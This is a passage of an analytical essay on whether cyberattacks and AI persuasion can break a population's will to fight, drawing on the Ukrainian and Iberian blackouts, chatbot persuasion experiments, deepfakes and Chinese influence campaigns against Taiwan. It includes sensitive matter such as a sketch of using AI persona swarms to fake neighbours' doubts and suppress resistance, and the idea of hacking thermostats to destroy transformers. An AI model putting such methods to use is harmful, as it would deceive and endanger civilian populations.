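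In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) add that cyberattacks can easily fail to meet Schelling's conditions. Hackers rely on surprise, so victims often can't see the harm coming. Attackers also prefer to hide their identity to avoid retaliation, which leaves the victim unsure whom to obey. Because technicians can often repair the damage within hours or days, the victim may not need to give in.

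Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan find in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017) that cyber operations alone have limited power to coerce, but can help when combined with other kinds of pressure. They think cyberattacks work better for wearing down an opponent, blocking its military plans or cutting off its leaders than for punishing civilians. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), they point out that when leaders want to hit back, their hackers may not have access to a suitable target. Gaining access can take months, and the results are uncertain.

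*Cyber Compellence* (Jensen, Valeriano and Maness, 2017) reviewed cases from 2000 to 2014 and found that states rarely won concessions through cyber coercion. The successes usually involved the United States damaging the target's systems.

Criminals have had much more success with cyber coercion. Uren cites an estimate that victims paid more than $1 billion in ransoms for their data in 2023. Colonial Pipeline paid about $4.4 million. Ransom demands work because they meet Schelling's conditions. The gang names a price, usually well below the cost of staying shut, and wants a reputation for restoring data after payment so that future victims will pay too. A company's managers can also decide within days without consulting the public. A state that wanted America to abandon an ally would be demanding far more, and Americans would have to trust it to keep its word afterwards.

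Fear of an attack could still influence a government before a war starts. The 2024 and 2025 assessments both said Chinese strikes would be meant to deter American military action, which is easier than making a country abandon a war it has joined. Officials who describe cyberattacks in catastrophic terms could make an American president more cautious, much as inflated forecasts of bombing may have influenced British ministers at Munich. Uren recognises that utilities need frightening warnings before they will act, but that ideally China would believe its access was worthless. Mazarr, however, doubts that foreign governments pay much attention to congressional testimony.

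### The hacked blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, Russian hackers broke into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Kostyuk and Zhukov describe it as the first publicly acknowledged blackout due to a cyberattack. Crews went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, restoring it to all customers within about six hours. A year later, hackers attacked a transmission station near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's electricity supply for roughly an hour.

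Neither blackout led to a visible movement for concessions, but both were far too short to test whether people would give in. Their shortness still matters, because the companies restored power in an evening after an attack in 2015 that the hackers had spent months preparing.

Kostyuk and Zhukov compared 1,841 cyberattacks between August 2013 and February 2016 with 26,289 physical operations by government and pro-Russian forces in the first years of the war in eastern Ukraine. They reasoned that if the cyberattacks were coercing anyone, the other side should have fought less soon after a burst of them, but they found no such drop. The hackers also seldom responded to events on the battlefield. Kostyuk and Zhukov found the same lack of connection between 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence in Syria's civil war.

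Most of the attacks the two researchers studied were minor, such as flooding a website with traffic until it failed. They also measured the behaviour of fighters rather than the will of civilians. They compare cyberattacks with aircraft in the First World War, when armies hadn't yet learned what aircraft could do. That caution is reasonable, but bombers became much more powerful over the next thirty years and still didn't make civilians force their governments to surrender.

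Russia had more experience by the time of its full invasion in February 2022. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman finds that a large opening wave of data-wiping attacks may have added to the chaos in Ukraine, but that later attacks did negligible damage. In December 2023 hackers shut down Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service, many of them for days. The following month another cyberattack left some 600 apartment buildings in Lviv without heating for almost two days. These were serious disruptions, but missiles and drones have caused much longer ones because they destroy equipment such as transformers, which wiping a computer leaves intact.

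### A day without power in Spain and Portugal

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was larger than any blackout hackers have caused. At 12:33, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off more than 50 million people. According to Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, the Spanish system lost 15 gigawatts in five seconds, about 60 percent of the power the country was using. Trains stopped, traffic lights went out, and phone networks failed as their batteries ran down.

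Sánchez didn't rule out an attack at first, and false reports blaming Russia spread online. A Spanish government inquiry later found no sign of a cyberattack, and European grid experts traced the collapse to a runaway rise in voltage. But for several hours, many people had reason to think that a foreign power might have caused the blackout.

During the blackout, shoppers bought up batteries, radios, candles and bottled water. Rescuers took about 35,000 passengers off stranded trains. Strangers directed traffic at junctions, people gathered round radios, and bars kept serving drinks. Spain put 30,000 police officers on duty, and there was no widespread looting. Several people died, including a family of three who are thought to have been poisoned by fumes from their generator. Almost everyone had power again by the next morning.

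A longer blackout, one in winter, or one followed by a threat to cause another could have gone very differently. People also don't always behave this well. During a single night without power in July 1977, looters and arsonists damaged more than 1,600 shops in New York, where many people were already poor, hot and angry. When the city lost power again in 2003, it stayed mostly calm. Existing tensions seem to matter at least as much as the loss of electricity. Even in 1977, the looters weren't asking their government for anything that a foreign enemy could have used.

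### Fear, anger and deaths

Survey experiments can test how people react when they know that someone has attacked them, which Spain's blackout couldn't. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross, Daphna Canetti and a colleague showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television-style news reports of attacks on critical infrastructure. They randomly assigned each person a report of either a cyberattack or a conventional attack, with or without deaths, then asked them about military retaliation.

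Among participants who watched invented news reports, only cyberattacks that killed people produced strong support for retaliation. Anger, rather than anxiety or a sense of threat, linked the reports to that support. The participants were in no danger, and the researchers asked about retaliation, not about giving in to an enemy's demands. Still, the results suggest that coercion by cyberattack would be difficult. An attack that kills nobody may not make people want to retaliate, but it's also unlikely to do enough harm to change a country's policy. An attack that does enough harm, by poisoning water or shutting down hospitals, would probably kill people and make the survivors want to retaliate.

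Non-lethal cyberattacks can still lower morale. In *Cyberterrorism* (2017), Gross, Canetti and Dana Vashdi reported that such attacks made participants in Israeli studies more anxious and insecure. But people who felt more threatened became more willing to accept government surveillance and military retaliation. As in bombed Germany, fear was a poor predictor of wanting to give up.

### What AI changes

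AI weakens some of the practical limits that Borghard and Lonergan described. Breaking into a network used to take skilled people weeks or months, so an attacker had to choose a few targets. AI agents can now search for weaknesses in many networks at once, and they can try again when defenders remove them. An attacker who can regain access quickly has less to lose by using that access.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them. On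 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

The number of people without service at one time depends on how quickly engineers restore each service as well as on the number of attacks, so more attacks don't necessarily cut off more people at once. If attacks continue at a steady rate, the number of services down at once is roughly the number of successful attacks a day multiplied by the days each repair takes. The figures below are invented.

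| Successful attacks a day | Time to restore each service | Services down at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 days | 10 |
| 50 | 2 days | 100 |
| 50 | 12 hours | 25 |
| 50 | 2 weeks | 700 |

A tenfold increase in attacks has the same effect as a tenfold increase in repair time. Cutting repair time from two days to twelve hours would prevent three-quarters of the damage. The United States has around 50,000 community water systems, so even 700 failures would leave almost 99 percent of them working. Attackers would try to hit the relatively few that serve big cities, but those systems can usually afford better security.

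With pre-positioning, hackers could instead save up hundreds of points of access and use them all on one day. Repair crews, spare parts and outside experts would run short everywhere, so each repair would take longer. This is the scenario that worried Easterly, and AI makes it easier to prepare. But the attack would use up most of the hackers' access and alert every other utility. To keep 500 services down when each repair takes two days, the hackers would need 250 new successes a day. AI would have to provide those while defenders were intensively searching their networks.

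Defenders have AI too. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University considered how AI might change nine common arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 other claims about the character of cyber conflict. Lohn found 44 likely effects and concluded that they don't add up to a single answer about which side will benefit.

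An episode in October 2026 showed both effects. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, and its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their own sites for fear of AI-assisted attacks (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). The defenders seem to have acted in time, though fear of an attack still restricted access to some sites for a few days.

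Water plants and power stations are harder to protect in this way. Website owners can install a fix in minutes, but Noyes writes that much of the equipment controlling the American grid is decades old and communicates without encryption. Operators also can't casually restart a machine that supplies a city. One argument Lohn considers is that defence requires reliability. An attacker can let an AI agent fail a hundred times, but an operator who lets one change the settings of a live plant may not be able to tolerate a single mistake. AI could therefore protect banks and websites well while small utilities remain poorly protected.

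When attacks are easy to launch, it is also harder for a coercer to make a believable promise of relief. Suppose China shut down several water systems and offered to stop if America stayed out of a war. If criminal gangs and other states were attacking water systems every day with the same AI tools, Americans would have little reason to think giving in would make them safe. Malicious software can also spread further than its makers intend. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide and even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft.

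### Preparing the public

A country can also speed up repairs and teach people how to manage in the meantime. Finland and Sweden call this total defence, which means preparing all of society, not only the armed forces, to keep functioning in a crisis or war.

Finland built its system after the Soviet Union invaded it in 1939 and kept it when the Cold War ended. Every ministry must have a plan for maintaining essential services, and hundreds of public and private organisations take part in national exercises. Finland also brings politicians, business people and journalists together for courses on crisis response, according to Brookings' *Why the US needs a total defense strategy based on resilience*. People who have met and practised together should be able to restore services faster.

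Sweden revived its own system after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In 2018 the government sent every household a booklet, *If Crisis or War Comes*, with advice on coping without power, heating, water and phones. The booklet also told Swedes that "all information to the effect that resistance is to cease is false". That instruction would make it harder for an enemy to use a blackout to spread false news of a surrender.

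Noyes wants the United States to adapt these ideas. He proposes that the government search critical networks one facility at a time and replace compromised parts, including Chinese-made equipment. A national council would coordinate spending on resilience. To qualify for public money, utilities would have to pass independent tests, including a test of their ability to restart after a total blackout. States would hold yearly drills for long power and water outages, and a volunteer corps would learn to run shelters and distribute supplies. Noyes argues that an enemy has less reason to attack if the attack seems unlikely to achieve much.

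His other main proposal is riskier. He would treat pre-positioning as preparation for an attack and respond automatically with cyber operations against the hackers' networks and economic penalties against their government. But Chinese hackers have already crossed that red line, so the United States would have to start punishing China at once or show that it would not enforce the line. Vish, who also wants a red line, recalls that President Biden threatened Russia over ransomware in 2021 but turned to other priorities when Russia invaded Ukraine. She recommends penalties that Washington can easily impose and lift, such as stricter enforcement of existing trade laws.

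Preparation is a safer bet because it helps no matter who or what causes the failure, including a runaway voltage or a storm. Nobody has shown that it makes people more willing to continue a war. Ukraine had no comparable programme for its whole population before 2022, and its people have endured far worse than Finland's exercises simulate. The Finnish model can more plausibly reduce the harm.

Finland's approach may also be hard to copy. Finland has 5.6 million people who mostly trust their institutions. In America, private companies own much of the infrastructure, and Noyes admits that confidence in the federal government is close to a record low. During a blackout, people who distrust official announcements may believe rumours about poisoned water or a secret surrender. A household with a week's water and a battery radio at least has more time to decide whom to believe.

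## Can AI persuasion weaken a population's will to fight?

An enemy who can reach people by radio or phone can try to talk them out of fighting. Persuasion should provoke less anger than bombing because it doesn't destroy homes, and it directly targets people's willingness to concede, which punishment has often failed to increase. Chatbots have become very good at changing political opinions, and they now beat champion debaters in text conversations. But changing someone's mind about housing policy in a paid survey is very different from persuading them to accept an invader's terms, a problem armies had learned a good deal about before AI existed.

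### Leaflets and broadcasts

During the Second World War, the Allies dropped billions of leaflets on Europe. Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, two American sociologists who had worked in Allied psychological warfare, examined the results in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948). They relied mainly on interrogations and opinion polls of prisoners to study why German soldiers in the west had fought on long after they had any real chance of winning.

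Shils and Janowitz found that a soldier's resistance depended mostly on the men immediately around him. He kept fighting while his company fed him, his officers looked after him and his friends were still there. Leaflets attacking Hitler or the justice of the war had little effect. Appeals did better once a unit had lost its officers, run short of food or been cut off. The most successful leaflet was a pass that promised decent treatment to any soldier who surrendered with it. It met Schelling's conditions, because it told a man in danger exactly how to escape.

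The historian Omer Bartov later argued in *Hitler's Army* (1991) that units on the Eastern Front lost men too quickly for friendship to hold them together, and that Nazi belief and brutal discipline did so instead. On both accounts, enemy propaganda achieved little until the army was already disintegrating.

Radio let propagandists reach civilians. In early 1940, about six million people in Britain regularly listened to English-language broadcasts from Germany, whose best-known announcer was nicknamed Lord Haw-Haw by the British. Many listened for amusement or for news that British censors had withheld, and the broadcasts did not produce a peace movement. The main difficulty in judging influence operations is still that counting listeners is far easier than measuring whether they changed their minds.

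### What chatbots can do in a few minutes

Experiments can measure changes of opinion directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who each chatted with one of 19 AI models, for nine minutes on average. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

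Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the shift of 2 to 3 points in candidate preference was larger than the average effect of political advertising. The effects were bigger in Canada and Poland, according to Scientific American. The largest effect was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue on which few voters have lifelong loyalties.

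In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare, but AI still shifted opinion 4.6 points more than they did. In a second contest, the debaters practised against the model and studied what it would have said in their place, and the gap remained about 4 points.

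The table gives average effects on scales of 0 to 100. The third row includes only people who answered again months later.

| Experiment | People | Effect straight after the chat | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), British political issues | 76,977 | 9.4 points | 36–42% after one month, measured for one model |
| Lin and colleagues, American presidential candidates | 2,306 | 2–3 points | About a third after one month |
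| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), British policy issues | 2,782 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

AI persuasion has real effects, but they fade. The largest effect shrank by seven-eighths within a year, though by then the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. An attacker would have to keep people persuaded for as long as the war lasted, or time the campaign for a moment of decision.

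### Facts, real and invented

Chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many claims. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals, and the most effective was to provide information. Designs tuned for maximum persuasion moved opinion by 15.9 points and made 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of about 6. The debaters lost for the same reason. They took a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI wrote almost 300 in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

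Fact-checking rated about 30 percent of claims from the most persuasive designs as inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the source of the persuasion, because instructing a model to use invented information did not make it more convincing. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied.

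A state will therefore find lies about as useful as facts, as long as nobody corrects them. It also won't need a leading laboratory's best model. In 2025 the researchers took a small open model that can run on a laptop and added a second program that picked the most promising of at least twelve draft replies. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model.

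Tailoring messages to each person, which people often fear most, has added little. Across the 2025 experiments, giving the model personal information increased the effect by less than half a point. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence for tailoring. In that study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, politics and other basic details, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81 percent higher than against a human debater. This means that GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64 percent of the comparisons that weren't tied.

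That result compares tailored AI arguments with untailored human ones, so it can't isolate the effect of tailoring. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew the claim that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal details than without them. It also could not confirm that even the tailored model beat a human on topics where opinions were strongest. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

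### From opinions to actions

Wars depend on what people do as well as what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on causes including nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two studies, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The conversations that changed the most opinions didn't win the most signatures. AI changed the opinions of people who disagreed with the petition, but it mostly got signatures from people who already agreed with it.

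This suggests that, instead of trying to convert the majority, a hostile state could more easily find people who already want to give in and encourage them to act. The third of Ukrainians who would hand over Donbas for guarantees are a large group to draw on. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, while a Ukrainian who marched for concessions under martial law, or a soldier who deserted, would risk prison. Nobody knows how quickly AI's influence declines as acting becomes harder and riskier.

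### When nobody asked for the conversation

In all these experiments, people were paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were not looking for such a conversation. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

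The secret campaign shifted support for a specific payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, while a single open argument with a chatbot shifted it by 21 points. The chatbot found few openings for the subject and raised it in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, so 40 percent of the targeted users never encountered it. Users who had more conversations in which the subject came up didn't change their minds more, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Targeted users were also more likely than the control group to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

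The experiment probably made secret persuasion easier than it would be in a war, because the researchers chose a subject on which people hold weak opinions and which is close to everyday worries about money. But the war in Iran came up in only 0.7 percent of conversations, even though the participants' country was fighting it. People being bombed would talk about their war far more and have more reason to ask a chatbot whether it was worth continuing. A state might also do better by training its model to persuade rather than only changing its instructions.

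The change in national opinion is roughly the share of people reached, times the change in each person's opinion, times the share of that change that lasts. If one citizen in twenty had a full conversation of the kind in the 2025 study, national opinion after a month would have moved by 0.05 × 9.4 × 0.4, or about 0.2 points (0.3 with the most persuasive design). If every adult had the same conversation, the change would be 3.8 points, which could decide a close election but is much smaller than the swings in Ukrainian opinion since 2022.

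Officials sometimes leave reach out of this calculation. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) cite a Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 percent of the time, and note that a smaller shift could decide some elections. The Swiss researchers had secretly posted AI-written arguments on an online forum where members ask strangers to change their minds, which few voters and even fewer soldiers do.

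### What a war would change

An enemy's chatbot would face obstacles that the experimenters' chatbots didn't. People would have to be willing to talk to it, and governments can restrict access to enemy platforms, as Ukraine did when it banned several Russian social networks years before the full invasion. Friends, newspapers and officials would argue against it, whereas participants in the experiments usually heard no rebuttal after talking to the AI. People would also be harder to persuade because they would have more to lose. Ukrainians who decide to accept occupation are giving up their homes and perhaps their safety, while British adults who change their minds about a transport policy lose little.

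How people react to a message also depends on whether they suspect an enemy is behind it. Labelling a message as AI-written hasn't made it less persuasive in experiments, and the Americans in Lin's study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). But in *Reactions to China-linked Fake News*, Bauer and Wilson showed people in Taiwan a real rumour that defamed their government, along with a rebuttal, and participants became more hostile to China, though neither text mentioned it. Bauer and Wilson found, at best, mixed evidence that the rumour divided Taiwan's parties further.

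War could also make people easier to persuade. Shils and Janowitz found that appeals worked on hungry, isolated soldiers whose units were collapsing, and a family that has spent a month without heating might listen to arguments it would have dismissed before the war. No experiment has tested AI persuasion on people under attack, and an ethics board would probably not allow one that urged them to surrender.

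KIIS came closer to measuring willingness to concede when it varied the guarantees in the Donbas deal. This changed acceptance by more than almost any chatbot has changed an opinion. Respondents were reacting to different terms, not to arguments for peace, which suggests that an attacker's most useful message would be about facts people can't easily check, such as whether help is coming.

### Fake surrenders and real bombs

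On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full invasion, hackers put a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. It was a deepfake, a likeness of a real person made with AI. The head didn't quite fit the body and the voice sounded wrong. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might try this, Zelensky answered the same day with a real video, and Facebook and YouTube removed copies of the fake. No Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of it.

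Anyone can now make a much better fake, but better pictures wouldn't have stopped the real president from replying within hours, which was the hackers' main problem. A false order to surrender would be more dangerous if it arrived when phones and television were down and soldiers couldn't check it with their commanders. Sweden prepares households for that situation by advising them to treat as false any report that resistance has ended.

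On 23 June 2025, during its war with Iran, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. During the attack, a network of fake X accounts posted a video of the prison gate exploding and urged Iranians to free the inmates. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concluded that the video was AI-made and that an Israeli government agency or its contractor was probably running the network. News organisations repeated the video before anyone exposed it, but genuine users engaged little with the accounts' posts, and no uprising followed.

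Fabricated war footage circulated again in 2026, when Washington and Israel openly hoped Iranians would overthrow their rulers. By then the Iranian government had shut down the internet, so many of the people such content might have influenced couldn't see it. GAMAAN's June survey measured the combined effect of the bombs and all the messages, so it can't show whether the messages had any effect of their own.

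### Counting views

In one older campaign, online images may have helped to break an army. When the Islamic State advanced on the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, it flooded social media with images of its convoys and its brutality under a single hashtag. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence procurement agency, mentions the hypothesis that this helped to lower the defenders' morale. The city fell within days to a much smaller force. But Iraqi units had far fewer men than their payrolls listed, and senior commanders fled before most of their troops did. As in the German case, the propaganda reached units with little cohesion.

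Meier thinks AI's main contribution is flexibility and volume, since propagandists no longer need a photographer or an old picture that someone might recognise. He also describes the "breakout scale", which analysts use to rate influence operations. An operation scores low if its messages stay in one community on one platform, and high if they spread to many platforms, the mainstream press and well-known people. The scale helps analysts decide which operations deserve attention, but it measures only how far messages spread.

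Propaganda can get millions of views without changing people's minds. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched the survey answers of about 1,500 Americans with the posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency that had appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and most of those were already strong Republicans, who needed no persuading. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

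### Taiwan under constant pressure

China's campaign against Taiwan is a long-running test of whether propaganda can weaken a society before a war. Chinese strategists call this cognitive warfare, meaning an effort to shape an opponent's perceptions and decisions. A Taiwanese research group quoted by Taiwan News says China spreads false stories about the island's armed forces to weaken people's confidence and their will to defend themselves. During Chinese drills in April 2023, posts falsely claimed that missiles had crossed Taiwan's airspace while its military was "still sleeping", according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center. Another common theme is that America can't be trusted.

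Local people spread much of this propaganda. Columbia Political Review's *The Irony behind the Rise of “America Skepticism” in Taiwan* traces the phrase "chess piece", for Taiwan's role in American strategy, through Chinese officials, a pro-Beijing newspaper and Taiwanese politicians. Some of those politicians presumably believe the description, which makes the campaign harder to counter, because doubting an ally is a legitimate opinion and sometimes a correct one. Their sincerity also makes the effect of foreign propaganda nearly impossible to isolate.

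Polls in Taiwan give a mixed picture of morale and willingness to fight. The Tribune's *IORG warns of China's psychological warfare, exposes Taiwan defeatism narrative* reports that nearly 46 percent of people in one survey were pessimistic about Taiwan's economy and security, though not all of them accepted the claim that China was the answer. The Diplomat (2025) reports that in five polls from 2021 to 2024, between 74 and 81 percent said they would fight a Chinese attack. The World Values Survey had found 84 to 86 percent between 1998 and 2012, and 77 percent in 2019. Willingness to fight therefore fell by several points before modern chatbots existed and has been roughly stable since.

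Polls about a hypothetical war may not predict what people do in a real one. Domino Theory's *Don't Let Willingness to Fight Polls Mislead You About Taiwan's Resolve* notes that only 56.9 percent of Ukrainians told the World Values Survey in 2019 that they would fight for their country. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainians queued to enlist. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev told the magazine that people's answers depend on what they think will happen if they don't fight. Someone who thinks peaceful coexistence with China is possible may refuse to fight, then change her mind when missiles land. If so, the most damaging propaganda would present surrender as harmless, but an attack would do much to discredit that claim.

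### Swarms of invented people

AI could expand these campaigns by running thousands of believable accounts at once. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of cooperating AI agents that imitate human social behaviour. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) builds on that work and defines a swarm as a group of agents that keep fairly stable identities, share information, adjust to how people react, and pursue a common goal with some independence from human operators.

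A traditional botnet mostly repeats the same message. Several states already use AI to write posts for many invented people, but human operators still direct these personas closely. An AI swarm would join a neighbourhood group, chat about football for months, remember earlier conversations, and express doubts about the war only when the group seemed receptive. It could try a hundred versions of a rumour and spread the one that worked.

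The experiments suggest that a swarm might matter because long conversations persuade better than short posts. A swarm could hold millions of these conversations without the paid participants that researchers rely on. A person who hears the same doubt from ten apparently separate acquaintances may also conclude that most people share it. But the secret chatbot barely changed its users' minds, even with a month to earn their trust. A swarm would also have to keep its accounts open while platforms look for them, and interest people who would rather talk about something else.

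So far, the warnings are about what such systems could do. The 2026 analysis found that the components are emerging, but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University disclosed documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents described AI-driven personas, profiles of American politicians, and work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company denied it. Sales documents are good evidence of ambition, but the company had reason to make its product sound effective. Schroeder and colleagues consider the ultimate impact "not predetermined".

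### Making people doubt each other

A persuasion campaign might weaken a population's will to fight by changing what people expect of each other, even if it changes nobody's view of the war. Someone may be willing to resist an occupier only if they expect enough neighbours to join them, since resisting alone is dangerous and useless.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 percent of a town will resist regardless, 20 percent never will, and the remaining 40 percent will join only if they expect at least 60 percent of the town to resist. If they believe that 80 percent are ready, they join, and 80 percent resist. If an AI swarm convinces them that only half are ready, they stay at home. Resistance then falls to 40 percent, close to the false estimate, even though nobody has come to like the occupier more.

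This seems a more promising use of AI than argument, because it requires only a small change in belief and the fake accounts themselves serve as the evidence. But people have other ways to judge whether their neighbours will fight. They can see volunteers in the street, and a government can publish polls or call people up, so that they have a legal duty to fight and needn't guess who else will. In a country that still governs itself, the swarm would have to outweigh all of that. It would have a better chance in occupied territory, where people hide their opinions and can't safely ask about anyone else's.

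Distrust can also work against the coercer. Citizens who want peace need to trust each other to organise and put pressure on their government. People who suspect that every account calling for a ceasefire belongs to the enemy will hesitate to join a peace campaign, and a government can dismiss real critics as foreign bots. Because deepfakes exist, a leader caught on video can also claim that the footage is fake. A campaign that only made everyone suspicious might damage the war effort while protecting the government from the protests that punishment is supposed to produce.

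### Persuading the countries that pay

Ukraine and Taiwan both depend on allies, whose citizens have less at stake and aren't under attack. Those citizens resemble the volunteers in the persuasion experiments more than a besieged population does. They read the attacker's arguments in safety, care only moderately about the issue, and may not suspect where the arguments come from.

Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They showed 8,221 Americans either real articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns or versions written by GPT-3, an early language model, on subjects such as American sanctions and drone strikes. Without an article, 24 percent agreed with the propagandists' claim. About 44 percent agreed after reading the AI's version and 47 percent after reading the original, so the AI's main advantage at that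 time was cost. The researchers asked for opinions right after people had read the text and didn't test whether the effect lasted.

Reaching allied publics has been harder. A Russian campaign called Doppelganger copied the websites of Western newspapers and filled the copies with false articles, many of them opposing aid to Ukraine. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, studied leaked files from the Moscow contractor behind the campaign. He argued that the company exaggerated its success to its funders and treated Western alarm as proof that the campaign was working, so warnings from Western governments and reporters helped it justify its budget.

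Opinion in allied countries can still change a lot. In March 2022, 9 percent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that the United States was giving Ukraine too much support. By December 2023, nearly half said so, and Republicans in Congress were blocking a large aid package. Russian propaganda may have contributed, but Trump and other Republican politicians were making the same case openly to people who already trusted them. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, but the swing of about 40 points is far larger than the experiments suggest a covert campaign could produce.

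If persuading voters abroad did work, it would work mainly as denial, meaning that the society under attack would give in because it expected to lose. In the invented example from Pape's formula, resisting was worth 60 − 40 = 20. If the target's main ally leaves and the target's chance of success drops from 0.6 to 0.35, resisting is worth 35 − 40 = −5 and the target concedes.

Losing an ally's support does not always weaken a population's will to fight. Ukrainians did not become more willing to hand over Donbas when American support weakened in the autumn of 2026, perhaps because European governments were still helping. In Afghanistan in 2021, by contrast, the army had fought for years with heavy losses but dissolved within weeks as American forces left. The US government's inspector general for Afghanistan later judged that the decision to withdraw was the single most important factor in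 the collapse. Americans had reached that decision after twenty years of an expensive war they no longer expected to win, and the Taliban's roadside bombs had influenced them far more than its propaganda.

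## Could much more capable AI win without breaking a society's will?

An attacker whose AI invented weapons that nobody could resist would have little reason to care what civilians wanted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the boldest version of this idea. It defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about the speed of invention than about any one weapon. Suppose a laboratory ran 10,000 copies of an AI that did world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, ten years of AI development would take one year. The first country to reach this point could quickly develop later generations of military technology while its rivals were still building the weapons they had already planned. They compare that country's position to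 that of the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country overpower others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with advanced drones, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also neutralize rivals' nuclear weapons and leave them unable to resist the leading country. The cyberweapon would have to do much more damage than the hackers who cut Ukraine's power for a few hours in 2015. One method the paper mentions is hacking digital thermostats to switch on and off every few minutes, which could send surges through the grid and burn out transformers that take years to replace.

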